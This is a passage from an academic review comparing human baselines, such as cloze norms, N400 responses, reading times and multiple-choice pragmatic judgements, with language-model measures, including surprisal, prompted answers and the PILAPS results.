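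The researchers designed the comparison to favour cloze. They used data from an experiment that had deliberately varied cloze probability, and they removed every word that no one had given in the cloze task. This left 15,551 brain responses to words in 94 sentences.

Surprisal from GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT fitted the N400 better than cloze surprisal did. Adding any of these three to cloze improved the fit, but adding cloze to any of them did not. BERT and cloze together fitted better than either alone. Cloze fitted better than the largest GPT-2 and three older models.

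The smallest GPT-2 outperformed cloze in Nair and Oh's study, but the largest did worse than cloze in this one. The studies measured different things, and their choice of words may also have contributed to the difference. Michaelov and colleagues removed words with a cloze probability of zero, where GPT-2's finer resolution would help it most. If coarse measurement is the main weakness of cloze, cloze should do better on the remaining words.

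Sampling error in the cloze norms could still explain some of GPT-3's advantage. The words had an average cloze probability of .63, and with 30 respondents a word at that level has a standard error of about .09. Error of this size weakens the relationship between cloze and the N400. Michaelov and colleagues used GPT-3's exact probabilities, which have no sampling error, so their results don't show whether GPT-3 would still predict the N400 better than cloze if its probabilities were estimated from 30 samples per sentence.

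A model can greatly underestimate cloze probabilities and still predict the N400 well. ALBERT gave the words an average probability of .30, less than half the average human cloze probability, but it predicted the N400 better than human cloze probabilities did. The analysis put all the predictors on a common scale, so a model's performance depended on how its surprisal varied from word to word.

Models can also capture differences that cloze norms miss. In a sentence from an experiment by Ito and colleagues, Jack studied medicine and now works as a *doctor*, *patient* or *tenant*. Both *patient* and *tenant* had a cloze probability of zero and were equally implausible, but *patient* produced a smaller N400 than *tenant*. The difference resembles the one between *pines* and *tulips* in the Federmeier and Kutas experiment. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even two older models could account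 for the difference between *patient* and *tenant*.

### Should surprisal replace cloze?

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that N400 researchers use surprisal from good models in addition to cloze, or even instead of it. Surprisal is cheaper and more fine-grained. It also has a theoretical advantage, because a language model learns only from text, so its success in predicting the N400 shows how much of the N400 the statistics of language could explain. When cloze responses predict the N400, we can't tell which kinds of knowledge people used to produce them.

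Nair and Oh object that a measure can fit human data for the wrong reasons. A language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read and has perfect access to every earlier word in the passage. It may distinguish between improbable words in ways that happen to track reading times, even if readers don't predict those words. Nair and Oh therefore want experiments on whether people's expectations are that fine-grained. Slaats and Martin (2025) make a related argument from simulations in *What's surprising about surprisal*. They explain why surprisal fits human data so well, but warn that relying on it alone can hold back theories of how people build sentence structure.

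Surprisal can badly underestimate how hard a sentence is to read, so it is not a complete measure of difficulty. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers first take *raced* as the main verb and slow down sharply at *fell*, where they have to reinterpret the sentence. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models* cites research in which model surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown in such sentences.

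The same paper shows why a good fit doesn't establish that surprisal theory is correct either. It describes training GPT-2 further on people's reading times for sentences of this kind. The resulting models predicted the slowdowns in sentences they hadn't seen, and improved at predicting reading times for ordinary text. Surprisal can therefore explain the slowdowns if the model has suitable probabilities. But if researchers can adjust the probabilities until they fit, it is hard to say what evidence would count against surprisal theory, a problem the paper raises.

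The case for replacing cloze norms with model probabilities is strongest when a researcher only needs to predict reading times or N400s, for example to make sure that two sets of sentences are equally easy. Even then, the model has to suit the purpose. *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities* (2021) concludes that corpus probabilities can replace cloze for a word's grammatical form but not for the word itself. Researchers still have to judge models against human responses.

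### Two human baselines

Untimed cloze responses and fast measures such as reading times and the N400 lead to different conclusions about what people expect. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) note in *Prediction in reading* that readers usually look at a word for only 200 to 250 milliseconds, while people in a standard cloze task can think for as long as they like. Even the quick spoken answers in the Mandarin experiment took almost a second to begin.

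Even when Nakamura and colleagues matched the timing of their Japanese cloze and N400 experiments, the cloze answers reflected who was doing what to whom at a point when the N400 did not. They suggest that people in a cloze task must quickly settle on one word, while a reader can keep several possibilities open until the next word appears. A timed cloze task, which Nair and Oh recommend, would limit conscious reflection but would still measure production.

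Memory may also matter, because the whole context stays visible in the usual cloze task, whereas someone reading word by word has to remember it. In *The Presentation Format in Cloze Tasks Influences Syntactic Predictability*, Hristova, Lemke and colleagues found that the way they presented the context changed the predictability of the grammar but not of the meaning. This suggests that presentation format may matter little for tests such as CPRAG-102, whose answers depend mainly on meaning.

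A model can move closer to one human baseline without moving closer to another. Larger Pythia models match cloze answers better, but *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models* cites several studies in which larger models predict reading times worse. In Michaelov's study, however, the largest model fit the N400 best, so reading times and the N400 don't always agree either. A claim that a model is "human-like" should therefore specify which human measure it matches.

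Untimed cloze is a better baseline for testing inference than fast measures such as the N400, as Ettinger argued. A person who needs two seconds to realise that Albert's father is handing him a shovel has still made the inference. Using the N400 as a baseline could also reward the wrong behaviour, since the smallest GPT-2 resembled it most closely in the role-reversal tests by showing no sensitivity to the roles. Fast measures are the right standard for testing whether a model forms expectations as people do while they read.

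Because association also affects untimed answers, researchers could learn more by collecting both timed and untimed answers to the CPRAG-102 items. If people gave *football* just as often under time pressure but gave *lipstick* much less often, the lipstick item would probably require more thought. A model's failure on that item would then be better evidence of a problem with inference than a failure on the football item.

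## Tests that use human judgements and choices as the baseline

In many recent tests of pragmatic inference, people or models read a short story and choose the best of several interpretations, or rate how well one fits, rather than supply a word. The human baseline is the percentage of correct choices or the average rating.

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) give the example of Nate, who is getting ready to go somewhere when his wife points to a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The correct interpretation is that she wants him to take the garbage with him.

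### Why tests offer a choice of answers

A cloze task can't easily test this inference, because no single missing word expresses it. If people explained what Nate's wife meant in their own words, they would phrase the same idea in many ways, and someone would have to decide which explanations were equivalent. Having people choose from ready-made interpretations avoids that problem.

Another reason to have models choose a numbered answer is that any chat model can do this, whereas most commercial models don't provide the probabilities that other tests need. To score BERT on the lipstick item, for example, Ettinger needed its probabilities for *lipstick*, *mascara* and *bracelet*. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) notes this lack of access, and *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*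 (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports that OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. GPT-4o's interface still provides them for 20 tokens, but these would rarely include *bracelet*.

Giving people answers to choose from also changes who decides what is correct. The expected word in a cloze task is whatever most people write, so people as a group can't be wrong. In a multiple-choice test, the test's writers pick the correct answer, and people may disagree with it.

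### Comparing mistakes as well as scores

Hu and colleagues tested seven kinds of inference, with 20 to 40 items for each. The stories involve white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, coherence between sentences, and breaches of Paul Grice's maxims, which are rules for cooperative conversation such as being relevant. In one item, a woman avoids a question about the man she was with last night by praising the latte. The human data came from 374 people.

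In most of the tasks, each wrong answer represents a particular kind of mistake. In the item about Nate, one wrong answer is the literal reading, that his wife wants to know his plans. Another, that she wants him to bring his friends over, is only loosely associated with going out.

People mostly chose the intended meaning, sometimes the literal one and rarely anything else. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the best models in the study, showed a similar pattern but chose the literal meaning more often. The smallest models answered roughly at random. A plain accuracy score would not distinguish a model that takes people too literally from one that is guessing.

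Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and gave 30 people only the speaker's words and the question. People and models both lost the most accuracy on irony and much less on metaphors and indirect requests. When the team scrambled the stories, the models still did reasonably well on most tasks, but nobody tested people on the scrambled versions. CPRAG-102 also lacks a human comparison for its altered contexts.

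### PILAPS: pragmatic inference in English and Mandarin

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, extended this approach to Mandarin Chinese and to television dialogue. Their test has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in each language.

| Part of the test | Items per language | Source | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed stories | 165 | The English items that Hu and colleagues used, with Chinese adaptations | None collected |
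| Brief dialogue | 718 | Indirect replies that mean yes or no, with Chinese adaptations | None collected |
| Extended dialogue | 60 | *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman* | 10 native speakers per language |

Language models drafted the Chinese adaptations, replacing English names and idioms with natural equivalents, and human annotators checked and revised them. The extended items in the two languages come from different programmes, so the human scores don't show whether one group understands irony better than the other.

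The extended items cover humour, irony and maxims. In one, Mark is ready to go home just as Tom arrives. Tom says he has only just got there, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." The correct answer is that Tom can now take Mark home, while the literal answer is that Mark is pleased by the coincidence.

Ten native English speakers and ten native Mandarin speakers, all students at the University of Cambridge, each answered the 60 items in their own language. This gave 200 answers per kind of inference in each language. The table compares their accuracy with that of the four larger models, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

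| Percentage correct | Humour, English | Irony, English | Maxims, English | Humour, Chinese | Irony, Chinese | Maxims, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |
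| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the average participant in five of the six columns and was one point behind in the other. The remaining four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scored below people in every column. Most of the models did fall short of people, as Cao and colleagues emphasise, but this reflects the choice of models, since half of them are small.

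Every model did worse on the extended dialogue than on constructed items about the same three kinds of inference. Gemini's average in English fell from 98.6 per cent on the constructed items to 86.7 per cent on the dialogue items. Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue makes models combine information from several turns and rely more on implicit cues. People averaged only 76.7 per cent on the dialogue items, so Gemini's score may have fallen simply because those items are more ambiguous.

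The humour items are a particular problem because the correct answer is whatever the scriptwriters wrote. In one item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and a friend tells him to look on the bright side. The correct punchline is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." Across the humour items, people chose a different ending about a third of the time, perhaps because they found it funnier.

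Gemini's largest leads over people were also on humour, 12 points in English and 18.5 in Chinese. Scripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are available online, so a model may have learned some of the punchlines. The researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but kept the wording of the dialogue. For irony and maxims, they wrote the correct answers themselves, so knowing the script would help less. Memorisation could explain part of the humour result, but the study doesn't test this.

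The models' wrong answers were more often literal than people's in all six columns. The difference was largest for Chinese irony, where 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15 per cent of people's. But the ten participants made only 20 errors on those items, so their 15 per cent is three answers. The difference was much smaller for English maxims, at 65 per cent for the models and 60 per cent for people. Gemini, the strongest model, didn't always fit the pattern. It made only 18 errors on the Chinese dialogue, and an average of 17 per cent of them were literal.

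### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

A multiple-choice test measures how well a model answers a question about language, which may differ from what the model predicts when it simply continues a text. Hu and Levy compared the two. One of their items begins "The archer released the", and the next word is either *arrow* or *interview*. The direct method compares the model's probabilities for those words as continuations of the sentence. The prompting method asks which of the two is more likely to come next and compares their probabilities as answers:

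$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(\text{arrow} \mid \text{sentence}) - \log P(\text{interview} \mid \text{sentence})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}} = \log P(\text{arrow} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{interview} \mid \text{question})$$

A positive difference means that the model prefers *arrow*. If a model could report its predictions perfectly, the two differences would be equal.

Hu and Levy tested models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, both by prompting them and by directly measuring the probabilities they assign to text. The two methods often gave different results, and they agreed less as the question in the prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting, with some exceptions among the larger models. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks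 the relevant knowledge. A model might choose *mascara* when asked about the lipstick item and still give *lipstick* a higher probability in the sentence itself.

Their six models came from the older Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, and later work has changed part of the conclusion. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on grammar and found that the direct method was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting was more accurate for larger ones. Prompting therefore does not always underestimate models.

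The two methods still agreed only weakly, at about .25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers to prompts matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model, so this result gives no evidence that a model answers such questions by using its own predictions.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a similar effect of size in 17 newer models with up to 35 billion parameters. The test depends on which word is emphasised. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. For the smaller models, using probabilities worked better than asking the model to choose between the two sentences, but the highest score, 95.3 per cent,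 came from asking Google's Gemma 4 31B to choose.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely write words in capitals or bold without a reason, which makes the probabilities of both sentences low and their comparison noisy. A second experiment supports this. When random symbols replaced the usual ways of marking emphasis, forced choice significantly beat probabilities in 12 of 34 cases, up from 5. Pasternak likens probabilities to production and prompted answers to comprehension, and argues that researchers need both.

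*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) is the only one of these comparisons that deals with conversational inference. People often take "The movie is good" to imply that it isn't excellent. Cho tested small, older models on 60 word pairs like "good" and "excellent". Prompting scored higher than using the models' probabilities in nearly all conditions, and the results of the two methods were only weakly correlated (−.15 to .27).

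*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) still cites Hu and Levy as a reason to measure probabilities directly. This makes sense for a study of what models predict, but it is a weaker reason to ignore prompted answers in a study of what a large model can infer.

### One item, four tasks

The lipstick item illustrates how much the task matters. The table gives invented results for four endings to "stop wearing that ____".

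| Ending | People who write it (out of 100) | Model's probability | People who choose it from three options (%) | People's average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lipstick* | 74 | .30 | 98 | 4.9 |
| *make-up* | 15 | .25 | not offered | 4.8 |
| *mascara* | 0 | .01 | 2 | 2.3 |
| *bracelet* | 0 | .0001 | 0 | 1.1 |

Free completion measures which words come to mind and how much people agree. It doesn't show the difference between *mascara* and *bracelet*, and it makes *make-up* look much worse than *lipstick*, although people rate the two almost equally.

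Comparing probabilities reveals small preferences that a hundred completions would miss. This model makes *lipstick* 30 times as probable as *mascara* and 3,000 times as probable as *bracelet*. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the model would choose correctly if asked. People also can't report such exact probabilities, so the human baseline has to come from another task.

Forced choice measures whether people or models can pick the best of the words on offer. It doesn't show whether they would have thought of *lipstick* themselves, and they can reach it by ruling out the other two. Some correct answers are also guesses. If a share $k$ of people know the answer and the rest choose at random among $m$ options, the expected accuracy is

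$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

An accuracy of 98 per cent on a three-option test implies that 97 per cent knew the answer, while 70 per cent on a two-option test implies that only 40 per cent did. Scores from tests with different numbers of options therefore aren't directly comparable.

Forced choice can also hide differences of degree. People infer "not all" from *some* more readily than they infer "not hot" from *warm*. When Cho asked Qwen2 models to choose between two interpretations, the models often chose the implied meaning for virtually every pair, so their scores were nearly perfect but did not distinguish strong inferences from weak ones.

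Ratings preserve differences between unlikely completions and allow several good answers. Quante's team used them to separate *wheelchair* from *bird* when neither was a likely completion. But ratings don't show which of the good endings people would use, and a model that rates *lipstick* highly might never produce it.

Testing a model with several tasks on the same item can help locate a failure. A model that chooses *lipstick* from a list but writes something unsuitable without the list can recognise the right answer but not retrieve it. If it also rates *bracelet* highly, it probably hasn't understood the situation.

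### How strong are the human baselines?

The studies differ in how many people they asked and in who decided what counts as correct.

| Baseline | People | Who decides the correct answer | Information about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze norms from Peelle and colleagues | At least 100 per sentence | The participants | Share of people giving each word |
| Plausibility ratings from Quante and colleagues | 8 raters | Nobody, since the result is an average | Spread of the ratings |
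| Hu and colleagues | 374 in total | The researchers who wrote the items | Share of people choosing each kind of answer |
| Cao and colleagues | 10 per language | The researchers, or the scriptwriters for humour | Kinds of wrong answer for each type of inference |

Ten people is a small sample for a baseline. The standard error of their 66 per cent score on the English humour items would be about 3 points if their 200 answers were independent, and about 11 points if all ten had given the same answer to each item, since there would then be only 20 independent results. The true figure is probably in between. Gemini's 10-point lead on English irony is a difference of two items out of 20. Cao and colleagues sensibly use the human scores only as a description and leave them out of their statistical tests.

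Neither multiple-choice baseline measures the best that people can do. The Cambridge students were native speakers at a selective university, which may have raised their scores, but their instructions asked for a first, natural interpretation. Participants in Hu's study had to answer as quickly as possible. Models don't face the same pressure, and Cao and colleagues also tested prompts that had the models reason before answering. Asking the models to consider what the speaker was thinking raised their average accuracy on the extended dialogue by 4.6 points.

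As with CPRAG-102, the average person's score differs from the score of the group's most popular answers. If 66 per cent of people chose the correct punchline for every joke, the average person would score 66 per cent and the most popular answers would score 100 per cent, with Gemini's 78 per cent in between. Cao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answers, so the most popular answers are arguably the fairer comparison.

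Ceiling effects are a growing problem. In *PUB* (2024), a set of multiple-choice pragmatic tasks, models still scored below people. *PragReST* (2026) reports a human score of 86.4 per cent on a subset of the constructed stories, and 85.8 per cent for a specially trained 14-billion-parameter model. Gemini averaged 97.5 per cent on the English constructed items in PILAPS. At that level, a higher score may mean only that a model agrees with the test's writers more often than other people do.

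A single human average can also hide large differences between items. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a test based on Chinese online comments, people scored 90.8 per cent on a random sample of 300 items. On 343 items that human reviewers had revised, they scored only 64.1 per cent, and their agreement fell from about .85 to .53. A model's errors on the revised items are therefore weaker evidence of a failure to understand than its errors on the random sample.

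Human disagreement doesn't explain every model error, however. *CEI* (2026), which tests whether models can infer emotions from indirect remarks, reports human majority agreement of 54 per cent. The best of its seven models scored 25 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The models also tended to do worse where people agreed more.

Researchers could make these baselines more informative by publishing how many people chose each option for every item. They could then check whether a model's answers are split between two interpretations when people's answers are. Cloze norms already allow this comparison for words.
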